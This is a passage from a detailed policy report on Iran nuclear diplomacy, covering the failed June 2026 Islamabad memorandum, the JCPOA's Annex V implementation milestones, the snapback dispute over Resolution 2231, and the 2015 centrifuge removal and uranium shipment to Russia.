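| In a final deal, due within 60 days | Agree a schedule for ending all sanctions | Agree how to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision |

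The parties would begin talks on the final deal, which would cover every nuclear question, only after they had started to carry out the measures on fighting, the blockade, shipping, oil and Iran's frozen funds. Iran had to reopen the strait at the start, but it did not have to take any nuclear step before getting the oil waivers. The parties agreed to set up an "executive mechanism" for monitoring, but they named no outside body to confirm the early steps.

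Two copies of the Islamabad memorandum differ on when the United States must make Iran's frozen funds available. In NPR's copy, the United States undertakes to do so "upon the implementation of this MoU". The copy in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) ends the sentence before "upon", so implementation starts only a discussion of how to release the money. Only NPR's version would have let Iran claim the funds within days.

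The oil relief came quickly. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, dated its licence 21 June and announced it the next day in *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026). OFAC's *General License X* was broader than anything in the JCPOA. It let buyers pay in dollars and even allowed American companies to import the oil. But it ran only to 21 August, whereas the memorandum had promised waivers until the sanctions ended. The licence contained no nuclear condition, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly linked it to Iranian commitments on the strait and the IAEA, according to The Express Tribune's *US authorizes Iranian oil sales amid talks on final peace deal* (2026).

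Within a week of the signing, the two sides were arguing about when inspectors could return to Iran's enrichment sites. On 24 June Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said inspectors would visit the sites. Both presidents had signed a text that provided for IAEA supervision, he said, and "to do that, we will have to inspect". Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, replied that Iran would settle the matter only in a final agreement and after practical action to end all sanctions. Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026) reported both statements in *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*.

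Gharibabadi had the better reading of the memorandum on timing, because it left the supervised dilution to a mechanism and schedule that the parties had not yet agreed on. Grossi had a stronger argument outside the memorandum, since Iran's safeguards agreement already required it to accept inspections.

The gap mattered because Iran had also promised to leave its nuclear programme as it was, and nobody could check that without access. In 2014 the inspectors knew Iran's stock of near-20% gas to a tenth of a kilogram, but by June 2026 they had been unable for a year to verify a reported 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Andrea Stricker, a nuclear weapons specialist, said she would have insisted on restored monitoring in the memorandum itself (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’*). Under her proposal, Iran would have given up little that it could not take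 back, and both sides would have had a known starting point.

### Revocation in July, expiry in August

The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the announcement. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and struck back (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July to discuss carrying out the memorandum.

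On 7 July the Treasury revoked the oil licence, 16 days after issuing it. OFAC's *General License X1* (2026) barred new purchases and loading from that day and gave companies until 17 July to wind down existing business. During those ten days, buyers had to pay any sanctioned seller into a blocked account in the United States. A seller still awaiting payment for a shipped cargo could therefore lose access to the money. OFAC gave no reason, but the law firm Squire Patton Boggs attributed the revocation to the renewed fighting.

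The 60 days for reaching a final deal ran out on 17 August. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that talks on sanctions and the nuclear programme had never begun because the United States had started violating the memorandum within weeks (Argus Media, *Iran says 60-day MOU window ‘no longer relevant’*, 2026). Davenport (2026) found in *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* that both sides had violated the ceasefire and that their contacts through mediators had barely covered nuclear questions. On 19 August Trump announced a campaign of "Economic Warfare" against Iran.

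### Why the collapse is a weak test

*The Peace That Was Not One*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, had noted in June that Washington wanted Iranian commitments first, while Tehran wanted economic benefits first. It warned that relief granted before the hardest issues were settled could look like payment for restraint. Many members of both US parties made a similar complaint. Vice President JD Vance, who had helped negotiate the memorandum, denied that Iran was getting anything for nothing.

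The parties fell out over control of the Strait of Hormuz before any of Iran's nuclear steps had fallen due. The collapse therefore does not show that these critics were right about the order, because Iran never had the chance to refuse a step after receiving relief. Takeyh (2026), in *Trump's Iran Deal May Be Over*, argued that Iran wanted authority over all Gulf shipping and resented the US Navy for escorting vessels along the Omani side. He judged that the strait mattered more to Tehran than the nuclear programme, on which he thought a settlement was possible.

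If Washington had held back the oil licence until inspectors returned, the same quarrel over shipping could still have broken out. The memorandum also faced conditions that the JCPOA never did. The parties had been at war for months, and Israel's prime minister said his country was not bound by the deal. The risk of renewed fighting was so high that neither side could put much value on future benefits, as in the example where a one-in-four risk of war was enough to stop the exchange.

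The episode gives firmer evidence on two narrower points. The United States could grant oil relief within four days of signing and cancel it within three weeks, so Iran's benefit was not secure even though relief came before Iran had to act. The parties had also set no date for inspections, so each could announce its own.

### The seven-day draft

The talks that followed moved towards smaller steps. In September Iran drew up a seven-step plan to reopen the strait and end the US blockade. On 25 October Qatari mediators presented their own draft, under which each side would take daily confidence-building steps for seven days, according to Reuters' *Qatari mediators present Iran with new deal to end the war* (2026). In *Iran sees only unacceptable ideas in latest mediation to end war* (Mills and Hafezi, 2026), a senior Iranian official said Qatar had made no offer, only put forward unacceptable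 ideas.

Iran still kept negotiating, and a draft was circulating when its negotiators left Doha on 1 November. Baghaei said the talks were based on Iran's September plan, which the parties could carry out faster than first proposed, according to Reuters' *Iranians have left Doha talks, draft proposal for US deal being circulated* (2026). Qatar, working closely with Pakistan, said it wanted an interim agreement in phases, in which each side would show its commitment by carrying out agreed measures. Its spokesman warned against expecting a breakthrough, as Xinhua's *U.S., Iran reviewing proposals, differences remain* (2026) reported.

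Daily steps would limit what either side could lose at any one point. Ship movements are also much easier to observe than a uranium stockpile, so the parties could check many of the steps without waiting for an inspectors' report. After the seventh day, both would continue to benefit from open shipping lanes and oil sales, as long as each believed the other would not close the strait or restore the blockade. The draft would still leave the nuclear exchange for later.

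The parties had not agreed to it by early December. Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the contacts had produced no significant progress when US envoys met the Qatari mediators in November. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations, while the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy insisted that the strait remained closed. The commander said traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month before the war to five or six a day, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

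Araghchi then set out two ways for the United States to earn Iran's trust, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). The United States would have to move first in both, either by meeting Iran's seven demands or by taking confidence-building measures that would let the two sides begin technical talks about those demands.

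## Writing the milestones: from Adoption Day to Termination Day

The parties to the June 2026 memorandum set no date for inspections and named no outside body to confirm the first steps. Iran and the E3/EU+3 (the six powers and the EU; the E3 are France, Germany and the United Kingdom) had settled both points for the JCPOA in *Annex V*, a six-page implementation plan. *Annex V* divides the deal into five "Days" and lists what each party had to do on each of them.

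### The five Days

| Day | Trigger | Iran | European Union | United States | UN Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day, 14 July 2015 | The negotiations end | Endorses the deal and starts planning the new monitoring with the IAEA | Endorses the deal, then the UN resolution | Endorses the deal | Receives the draft resolution and adopts it on 20 July |
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | 90 days after the Council endorses the deal, or earlier if all parties agree | Tells the IAEA that it will apply the Additional Protocol from Implementation Day; begins its preparations | Adopts a regulation ending economic sanctions, with delayed effect | Issues waivers with delayed effect | No new step |
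| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | The IAEA verifies the steps in paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11 | Has completed those steps | Ends most economic and financial sanctions | Stops applying nuclear-related secondary sanctions and removes names from its lists | Earlier resolutions end and narrower restrictions begin |
| Transition Day, 18 October 2023 at the latest | Eight years after Adoption Day, or the IAEA's Broader Conclusion if that comes earlier | Seeks ratification of the Additional Protocol | Ends its remaining proliferation sanctions | Seeks legislation to end the statutory sanctions; removes more names | Missile restrictions end |
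| Termination Day, 18 October 2025 | Ten years after Adoption Day, unless the old UN sanctions have returned | No new step | Ends all remaining measures under its Iran nuclear sanctions laws | No new step | Resolution 2231 ends and the Council closes the Iranian nuclear file |

The Broader Conclusion is the IAEA's finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities. To reach it, inspectors must be satisfied that the country has no undeclared material, which is much harder to verify than the removal of a given number of centrifuges.

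Annex V contains little technical detail. Its paragraph 15 cites numbered paragraphs of Annex I, which set out the limits and tasks, and Resolution 2231 cites paragraph 15. The Security Council could therefore adopt a short trigger without debating reactor design, and the IAEA had a fixed list to check. The list also has a twelfth item, further work at Fordow that Iran had to finish within a year after Implementation Day. The trigger stops at paragraph 15.11, so no relief depended on that work.

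In paragraph 8 of the resolution, the Council set the expiry at ten years after Adoption Day, which came three months after it adopted the resolution. In its press summary announcing the resolution, the UN (2015) instead counted the ten years from the resolution's adoption, which would have put the expiry on 20 July 2025. The difference mattered because the E3 triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, when the power to do so would already have lapsed under the summary's version.

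Some of Iran's commitments would have continued after Termination Day. Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the cap on Iran's uranium stock was to last 15 years, and IAEA monitoring of its uranium ore concentrate was to last 25 years. But after the tenth year, no Security Council resolution would have backed these commitments.

### Approval in Washington and Tehran

The 90 days before Adoption Day gave opponents in both capitals a chance to stop the deal.

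In May 2015 the US Congress passed a law that gave it 60 days to review any agreement and barred the president from lifting statutory sanctions in the meantime. To block the deal, opponents had to pass a resolution of disapproval and then override President Obama's veto. On 10 September, 58 of the 100 senators voted to end debate, two fewer than the 60 needed to proceed to a final vote, so the resolution never reached Obama.

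The deal thus went ahead even though a majority of senators opposed it. Obama had not submitted it as a treaty, which would have required the support of two-thirds of the Senate. This made the deal easier to start, but it also allowed a later president to withdraw without a vote in Congress.

Iran's parliament approved the deal on 13 October by 161 votes to 59, and the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, cleared it the next day. EA WorldView described this approval as delayed and reported that the Rouhani government hoped for the IAEA's verification by mid-December, a month before it came. Parliament did not ratify the Additional Protocol, a step the negotiators had left for Transition Day.

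### Legal acts signed in October and effective in January

Paragraphs 10 and 11 of Annex V required the EU and the United States to start preparing sanctions relief on Adoption Day. Under paragraphs 14 to 18, the relief would take effect only when the IAEA had verified Iran's nuclear steps.

European lawyers did this by separating the date a law enters into force from the date it applies. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1863* (2015) entered into force the day after publication, so ministers did not need to negotiate it again. But it would change nothing for companies until the Council "noted" that the IAEA's director general had presented a report confirming the steps in paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11. The accompanying regulations applied from the same date. The Council of the EU's *Information concerning the date of application of Council Regulation (EU) 2015/1861* (2016)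 records that they entered into force on 19 October 2015 and applied from 16 January 2016.

The US State Department's *Contingent Waiver of Certain Sanctions* covered parts of four laws, the oldest being the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996. On the same day, Obama (2015), in *Preparing for Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, directed four departments to prepare the other measures, including ending several executive orders. The waivers and these measures would take effect once the Secretary of State gave confirmation.

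John Kerry gave that confirmation on 16 January in a two-sentence statement that declared the US commitments "now in effect" (Kerry (2016), in *Statement by Secretary Kerry*). Some signatures were still needed after the October paperwork. The Hindu reported that Kerry also signed waivers that day and that Obama signed an executive order.

The UN had the simplest arrangement. In paragraph 5 of Resolution 2231, the Council asked the IAEA to report as soon as it had verified the listed steps. In paragraph 7, it decided that the earlier resolutions would end "upon receipt by the Security Council of the report from the IAEA".

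The three systems therefore left different amounts of discretion after the inspectors finished. The Security Council had none, EU ministers had to take formal note of the report, and Kerry had to make a statement that he could in principle have withheld.

Early drafting still helped Iran in all three cases. Its lawyers could read the texts granting sanctions relief before its engineers disabled any nuclear equipment, and disagreements over wording could emerge in October rather than January. The United States or the European Union could still have refused to act on a positive IAEA report, but the refusal would have been more conspicuous because neither could have blamed unfinished legal work.

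### Terminate, suspend, cease to apply, seek

The parties used several verbs for lifting sanctions, and how much of the sanctions law stayed in place depended on the verb. The table also includes Iran's comparable commitment on inspections.

| Verb | What it covered | What remained | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminate | Earlier UN resolutions | A procedure for restoring them | Any state still in the deal, through snapback |
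| Terminate | The parts of the EU regulation that bound companies | The EU decision behind the regulation | EU governments, by adopting a new regulation |
| Suspend | The matching parts of that EU decision | The full text, with no effect | EU governments, acting unanimously |
| Cease to apply | Sanctions in US statutes | The statutes | The US administration, by revoking or not renewing its waivers |
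| Terminate | US executive orders | The president's power to issue new ones | Any US president |
| Seek legislation | US statutes, from Transition Day | The statutes, until Congress changed them | Congress, which could simply decline to act |
| Provisionally apply | Iran's Additional Protocol | A signed but unratified agreement | Iran's government or parliament |

The EU's two verbs, "terminate" and "suspend", reflect how it makes sanctions. Member governments agree on a policy in a decision, and a regulation then puts it into effect, as the Council of the EU explained in the preamble to the 2015 act. On Implementation Day the EU ended most of the economic provisions of the regulation but only suspended the matching parts of the decision. European companies were free to trade, and Iran could point to the word "terminate". To bring the sanctions back, EU governments would have had to end the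 suspension and adopt a new regulation, but not draft the policy from the beginning.

The word "terminate" gave Iran the least protection when it applied to US executive orders, because a president can sign a replacement in a day, as President Trump did in August 2018. Repealing the statutes would have protected Iran much more, but the Obama administration could promise only to seek repeal, and most senators had just opposed the deal. Iran's government made a similarly weak promise for the same Day, which was to ask its parliament to ratify the Additional Protocol.

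The promises not to restore sanctions differed in the same way. In paragraph 26 of the JCPOA, the EU promised not to reimpose the sanctions it had terminated, subject to the dispute procedure. The US made the equivalent promise only for "the U.S. Administration", acting consistently with the separate roles of the president and Congress, so it did not commit Congress.

The United States still preferred waivers eleven years after the 2015 deal. US officials who read the draft June 2026 memorandum to journalists said it would waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

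Asking who can undo a measure alone, and how fast, is more useful to drafters of such a deal than arguing about which verb to use. The UN resolutions were "terminated", but a single dissatisfied government could start a process that restored them in 30 days.

### Triggers set by events and by dates

Implementation Day depended only on an event, with no set date. If Iran had taken three years to complete its nuclear steps, it would have waited three years for the main sanctions relief. This kind of trigger protects the party granting the benefit, because it gives nothing until the other side has finished.

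Setting a date for a benefit protects the party receiving it, because no inspector or political opponent can postpone the date. But the date arrives even if that party has not kept its promises.

For Transition Day the negotiators combined the two and chose whichever came earlier. The alternative, "whichever is later", would have produced a very different deal:

| When the IAEA reaches the Broader Conclusion | Transition Day under "whichever is earlier" | Transition Day under "whichever is later" |
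|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | October 2020 | October 2023 |
| October 2027 | October 2023 | October 2027 |
| Never | October 2023 | Never |

Under the version the parties adopted, Iran could receive the relief earlier if it was open enough for inspectors to reach the Broader Conclusion, but it would not lose the relief if they did not.

There was a reasonable case for the eight-year date. Inspectors usually need several years to reach the conclusion, and a single unanswered question about an old site can delay it. If further relief had depended on the conclusion alone, Iran could have kept every limit and still waited indefinitely. The other parties accepted the risk of owing Iran that relief after eight years even if it had broken the deal.

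The negotiators handled Termination Day better. It also had a fixed date, but that date would have no effect if the old UN sanctions had already returned.

### October 2023: the EU keeps its sanctions

Transition Day was set for eight years after Adoption Day, or earlier if the IAEA reached the Broader Conclusion. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and without it the IAEA could not reach that conclusion. The eight-year date still applied.

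On 18 October 2023 the EU was therefore due to end its remaining proliferation sanctions, although Iran had been exceeding the deal's enrichment limits for four years. The E3 had announced in September that they would keep their own sanctions, citing those breaches. The day before the deadline, the Council of the EU adopted legal acts to maintain the EU measures, including its arms and missile embargoes.

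Other steps planned for Transition Day also did not happen. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and did not ask Congress to repeal its sanctions, and Iran did not ratify the Additional Protocol. The UN's missile restrictions did end on 18 October, because they were set to expire on that date and nobody had triggered snapback.

Iran called the European decision a breach. In response, the E3 could cite paragraph 36 of the JCPOA, which allowed a party with an unresolved complaint to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". But the party first had to go through a dispute procedure, with set periods for the Joint Commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board. The E3 had opened the procedure in January 2020, and the two sides disagreed about whether the E3 had ever exhausted it.

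The drafters could have avoided this by making the date conditional. For example, Transition Day could have come after eight years provided that the IAEA's latest report showed Iran within its limits. The EU could then have kept its sanctions without appearing to break its own promise. Such a condition would need to allow for small overruns and give Iran time to correct them, or the powers could use a trivial excess to withhold all the sanctions relief.

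### Snapback and the missing Termination Day

The end date of Resolution 2231 also set a deadline for the E3. Snapback took 30 days, so they had to notify the Security Council by about 17 September 2025 or permanently lose the power to trigger it. They notified the Council on 28 August, declaring Iran in "significant non-performance".

The resolution to keep the sanctions relief in place needed nine votes. It received only four, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan (Mishra, 2025), so no permanent member had to use its veto. Russia and China then proposed postponing the snapback (Security Council Report, 2025), but the Council rejected that too.

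The earlier sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, which was 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, so official accounts give two dates. DiCarlo (2025), the UN's political affairs chief, used 27 September in *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback*, while the British delegate used 28 September in the transcript of the UN's *Non-proliferation* meeting. On 29 September the EU reimposed the sanctions it had lifted in 2016.

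Snapback cancelled Termination Day in two ways. Once the old sanctions applied again, paragraph 12 of Resolution 2231 ended several of the resolution's own provisions, including the ten-year limit in paragraph 8. Paragraph 9 also provided that the resolution would not expire as planned if the sanctions had returned. If the snapback was valid, Resolution 2231 continues without an end date. If it was void, paragraph 8 still applied on 18 October 2025, and all the resolution's provisions ended that day, including the power to use snapback.

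### Did the resolution end on 18 October 2025?

China, Iran and Russia hold that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Their UN envoys wrote to the Secretary-General that day that the E3 had stopped meeting their own commitments and had not exhausted the dispute procedure, and so could not invoke snapback (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 18 October 2025*). The E3's 2023 decision to keep their sanctions thus became an argument against them. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Statement on Expiration of UN Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025) added that the West had refused a six-month extension that would have left time for talks.

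The E3 (2025) replied that these claims had no legal basis. They pointed out that the UN Secretariat had notified all member states of the restored sanctions and put the sanctions committee's website and lists back online.

The E3 have the better reading of the resolution. Paragraph 11 required only a notification from a "participant State" that "believes" there is significant non-performance. The Council did not make the right to notify depend on the state's own compliance, and in paragraph 10 it merely encouraged the parties to use the deal's dispute procedure first. The other side has a stronger argument from the JCPOA, where paragraph 37 provides for a complaining party to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. It can also appeal to the wider legal principle that a party should not profit from its own breach. No court has ruled, and a clear sentence in the resolution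 about who could still use snapback would have narrowed the dispute considerably.

The disagreement extends to the IAEA. In December 2015 its Board had authorised it to monitor the JCPOA for up to ten years, or until the Broader Conclusion if that came sooner. In October 2025 Iran, Russia and China argued that the IAEA's mandate to report under Resolution 2231 had ended. They said the Board's decision was still valid and now the only guidance the IAEA had to follow, according to Iran International.

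The drafters had arranged for the sanctions to return without a vote that Russia or China could veto, but had not given the bodies that monitor the sanctions the same protection. The revived measures provided for a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the Council could appoint the panel's members only by consensus and never did so. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026, with 11 members in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

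Russia objected to holding that meeting at all, arguing that the Iranian nuclear issue was no longer on the Council's agenda. France answered that the restored resolutions required the Council to act. The US delegation said it would focus on finding a chair for the sanctions committee and updating its list of names (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)).

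A week earlier, the IAEA's Board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, while the committee responsible for enforcing the sanctions was paralysed (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). By 1 October, the US was pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

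The dispute also complicates any new deal. If the E3 are right, the Council would have to pass another resolution to lift the UN sanctions, and Britain, France or the United States could veto it. If Russia and China are right, there are no UN sanctions left to lift. A bank deciding whether to finance trade with Iran would have to know which view its government takes.

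## Removing centrifuges and shipping out uranium

In the 90 days between Adoption Day and Implementation Day, Iran had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and dispose of nearly all its enriched uranium. The six powers wanted both steps because each would lengthen Iran's breakout time.

### What Iran had and what it could keep

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015), dated 18 November, contains the last counts from before the work. The table compares them with the JCPOA's limits.

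| Centrifuges | Installed on 18 October 2015 | Limit | To remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1, main plant at Natanz | 15,420 | 5,060 | 10,360 |
| IR-2m, main plant at Natanz | 1,008 | 0 | 1,008 |
| IR-1, Fordow | 2,710 | 1,044 | 1,666 |
| Total | 19,138 | 6,104 | 13,034 |

Iran was using only about half of these machines. It fed gas to 9,156 of the IR-1s at the main Natanz plant and to four of the 16 cascades at Fordow. It had fed none to the IR-2m machines, a more powerful second-generation model. A smaller pilot plant at Natanz held about 700 more centrifuges, many of them advanced models being tested.

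The centrifuge limits are such specific numbers because they correspond to whole cascades. The limit of 5,060 at Natanz equals 16 cascades of 164 machines plus 14 of 174, and the limit of 1,044 at Fordow equals six cascades of 174. Inspectors could therefore start by counting 30 cascades at Natanz and six at Fordow.

Iran's enriched uranium was harder to count, because it existed in several chemical forms.

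| Enrichment | Form in November 2015 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | Gas | 8,306 kg |
| Up to 5% | Gas that Iran had fed into a plant making oxide powder | 4,334 kg |
| Near 20% | Gas that Iran had fed into conversion, by then oxide, reactor fuel, scrap and residue | 337 kg |
| Near 20% | Gas under IAEA seal, used as reference material for instruments | 0.6 kg |

Iran's uranium enriched to no more than 5% was equivalent to about 12,640 kg of gas, 42 times what Iran could keep. The part stored as gas had grown by another 460 kg since the IAEA's August report.

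The JCPOA limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to no more than 3.67%, "or the equivalent in different chemical forms". The last phrase closed a gap in the interim deal, which had capped only the gas. A separate rule covered uranium oxide enriched to nearly 20%, which was much closer to weapons grade. Iran had to make it into fuel plates for its research reactor in Tehran, send it abroad, or dilute it to 3.67% or less.

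### Taking out the machines

Iran first removed centrifuges that had not been enriching uranium, as Davenport noted in *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* (2015). Between 18 October and 15 November, it removed 4,112 IR-1s and 160 IR-2ms from Natanz and 258 IR-1s from Fordow, a total of 4,530, or about 160 a day.

The work then seems to have slowed. Stephen Mull, who coordinated the deal for the US State Department, told the Senate on 17 December that Iran had removed more than 5,000 centrifuges and would probably remove the rest within days (Mull, 2015, *Ambassador Stephen D. Mull's Remarks*). If the true count was close to 5,000, Iran had removed only about 500 in the previous month and then removed about 8,000 in the last 30 days before Implementation Day, or roughly 270 a day.

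Iran also had to cut the number of working cascades at Natanz from 54 to 30. It had stopped feeding gas into the plant by 28 October for an annual stocktaking. The IAEA reported that Iran resumed enrichment on 23 January 2016, a week after sanctions relief took effect.

Annex V set no order for the steps, so Iran could leave the biggest concession until last. Removing idle centrifuges did not reduce its production, and it could reinstall them later, but it could not recover uranium once a Russian ship had taken it away.

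Iran moved the surplus machines from Natanz's Production Hall A to Hall B in the same plant, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. It also moved the gas pipework that had connected the machines, along with equipment from one of the stations where operators draw off enriched gas. Rebuilding the cascades would require the pipes as well as the centrifuges.

The IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken down two large cascades of advanced centrifuges at the pilot plant, one of IR-2m and one of IR-4 machines, and put them in Hall B. In an IR-1 cascade that stayed in place, workers removed the rotors and electrical systems and injected epoxy resin into the pipes. Iran could still test small numbers of advanced centrifuges with uranium, but it had to weld the pipework so that the enriched and depleted gas flowed back together and no enriched uranium accumulated.

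Iran removed all nuclear material from Fordow, an underground plant. It also stripped one wing of its centrifuges, pipework and stations for handling uranium gas, and kept six cascades in the other wing. Two of these were spinning without uranium and two were idle. Iran converted the remaining two to make stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive forms of elements with medical and industrial uses. It chose cascades that had never contained uranium gas and disconnected them from the pipe that supplied the gas. From the other four, it removed the pipes that could have fed the output of one cascade into the next to reach higher enrichment.

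### The shipment to Russia

Iran's Supreme Leader had barred the uranium from leaving the country until the IAEA closed its file on Iran's past weapons work. The IAEA's Board closed it on 15 December. The next day Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the stock was ready to be shipped out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Finds Iran Did Weapons Work*.

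On 28 December a ship left the port of Bushehr for Russia. The Barents Observer's *Here comes Iran's low-enriched uranium* identifies it as the *Mikhail Dudin*. It carried more than 25,000 pounds (about 11,300 kg) of low-enriched uranium materials, according to John Kerry's statement in The Iran Primer's *Progress on Enacting Nuclear Deal* (2015). The cargo included all of Iran's material enriched to nearly 20% that was not already in finished fuel plates for the Tehran reactor. The Inquirer's *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal* reports that a State Department spokesman also listed uranium enriched to 5%, scrap metal and unfinished fuel plates.

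Iran received natural uranium in exchange, and several countries helped supply it. Kazakhstan's state uranium company delivered 60 tonnes on commercial terms on 27 December, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Supports, Participates in Implementing Iran Nuclear Deal*. Norway paid about $6 million for this uranium and its transport, as the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Norway assists in the implementation of the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme* (2015). Six Norwegian radiation experts monitored the transport, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *US thanks Norway for aiding Iran pact* (2015). Kerry also thanked Azerbaijan for a "key role" but did not say what it had done.

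Russia was to send about 140 tons of natural uranium, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran hands over 25,000lb of uranium to Russia*. It is unclear whether this included the 60 tonnes from Kazakhstan.

The swap let Iran's government present the shipment as a sale. Iran also seems to have received part of what it was owed just before the ship sailed, so it did not have to rely wholly on a promise. By the IAEA's figures, Iran had fed about 11 kg of natural uranium gas into its centrifuges for every kilogram of enriched gas it obtained. The foreign suppliers replaced some of that natural uranium, but Iran lost the years of work it had spent on enrichment.

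### Several weights for one stock

Public figures for the uranium differed by several tonnes. Salehi said about nine tonnes, while Kerry said more than 25,000 pounds (about 11.3 tonnes). Kimball's *Nuclear Deal Implementation Day* gave 8.5 tons. *Testimony of Ambassador Stephen D. Mull* (2016) put the stock before the deal at about 12,000 kg.

The figures probably differ mostly because they measure the weight of different materials. Uranium hexafluoride gas is only about two-thirds uranium by weight, so the 12,640 kg of gas equivalent contained about 8.5 tonnes of uranium, which matches Kimball's figure. Kerry's number falls in between, as expected for a mixed cargo of gas, powder and scrap.

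The same confusion arose during the negotiations. In April 2015 the White House said that Iran would cut its stock from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, without specifying the chemical form. Critics suspected that oxide would not count. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, by a former US official who had worked on the interim deal, pointed out that Iran had never held 10,000 kg of enriched gas, so the figure had to include oxide. The JCPOA's drafters removed the doubt by stating the limit in one chemical form at one enrichment level and counting everything else as its equivalent.

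### Where was the uranium in February?

Members of Congress later asked Mull where the shipment had gone. "It's on a Russian ship, in Russian custody, under Russian control," he told a House committee on 11 February 2016, according to The Tower. He was not sure it had reached Russia.

The answer embarrassed the administration, but it did not affect whether Iran had met the condition. The 300 kg limit applied to Iran's own stock, so inspectors had to measure what remained in the country. On 16 January the IAEA confirmed that Iran was within the limit, having sold and delivered the excess abroad or diluted it to natural uranium. Russia already had nuclear weapons and a large enrichment industry, so it had little need for Iran's uranium to make a bomb. The remaining risk was that Russia might send the material back, but Iran could not easily have hidden such a large delivery while inspectors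 were monitoring its plants.

### How the inspectors checked

Inspectors first had to establish what each plant held. Iran declared its inventory at Fordow and the Natanz pilot plant on 25 October and at the main plant on 31 October. Inspectors began checking each declaration the day Iran made it and were still working on all three in mid-November.

In this kind of check, inspectors count and weigh the containers and measure the enrichment of the contents, often by taking samples. The results never match the plant's records exactly, because instruments have a margin of error and some uranium sticks to the equipment. When the IAEA checked the powder plant in April 2015, for example, it found that Iran's declaration was correct "within the measurement uncertainties normally associated with such a facility".

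Centrifuges are easier to check because they can be counted individually. After inspectors counted the stored machines, they relied on cameras and seals to monitor them. Iran also allowed electronic seals that transmit their status to inspectors and devices on the pipes that continuously measure the gas's enrichment, so inspectors could learn of a change before their next visit.

Counting installed centrifuges would have been of limited use if Iran could secretly make new ones from undeclared parts. Iran therefore gave the IAEA a list of all its rotor tubes, the thin cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect them. Inspectors numbered and counted these parts and monitored the equipment that made them. Iran had thousands of spare IR-1 centrifuges and was not allowed to build replacements until it had 500 or fewer.

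Environmental samples take much longer to yield results. When the IAEA reported on 18 November, it had results only for samples taken by 29 July at the main Natanz plant and by 22 June at Fordow. Samples could show whether Iran had run its plants as declared in the past, but the results came too slowly to confirm what the plants contained on Implementation Day, so the IAEA had to rely on counting, weighing and continuous monitoring for that.

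The hardest uranium to measure was the residue inside the powder plant's pipes and vessels. In February 2016 the IAEA counted 20 to 40 kg of it towards the 300 kg limit, because Iran said it could recover that much. The IAEA (2016) verified in April that Iran had recovered 35.7 kg. Some residue remained, and the parties exempted some material of this kind from the limit.

Iran sent an estimate of the remaining uranium in July 2016, but the IAEA found it too high. In February 2017, 13 months after Implementation Day, the IAEA (2017) judged a revised figure of 99.9 kg consistent with its own assessment. An overestimate matters because a state could take uranium out of a plant and claim it was stuck in the pipes. The IAEA did not report that Iran had done this. The delay shows why drafters should allow a margin for residue instead of demanding an exact balance on Implementation Day.

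Monitoring cost little compared with the benefits that depended on it. The IAEA spent €15.2 million on monitoring the interim deal and preparing for the JCPOA, almost all of it from voluntary contributions by 31 countries. It expected monitoring under the JCPOA to cost €9.2 million a year.

### From two or three months to a year

US officials judged the steps mainly by their effect on breakout time. Before the deal, they had estimated it at two to three months. On 17 December, after Iran had removed more than 5,000 centrifuges, Mull still estimated it at less than 90 days. On 7 January, Kerry said that the shipment had raised it to nine months "overnight" and that completing the remaining steps would raise it above a year.

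The stockpile limit reinforces the centrifuge limit, because Iran would need more centrifuges to make material for a bomb quickly from a smaller stockpile. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* roughly estimated that Iran would need about 30,000 IR-1s to make enough material for a bomb in four weeks if it started with about 1,800 kg of 3.5% uranium. With only 300 kg, it would need about 65,000, because it would have to begin mostly from natural uranium.

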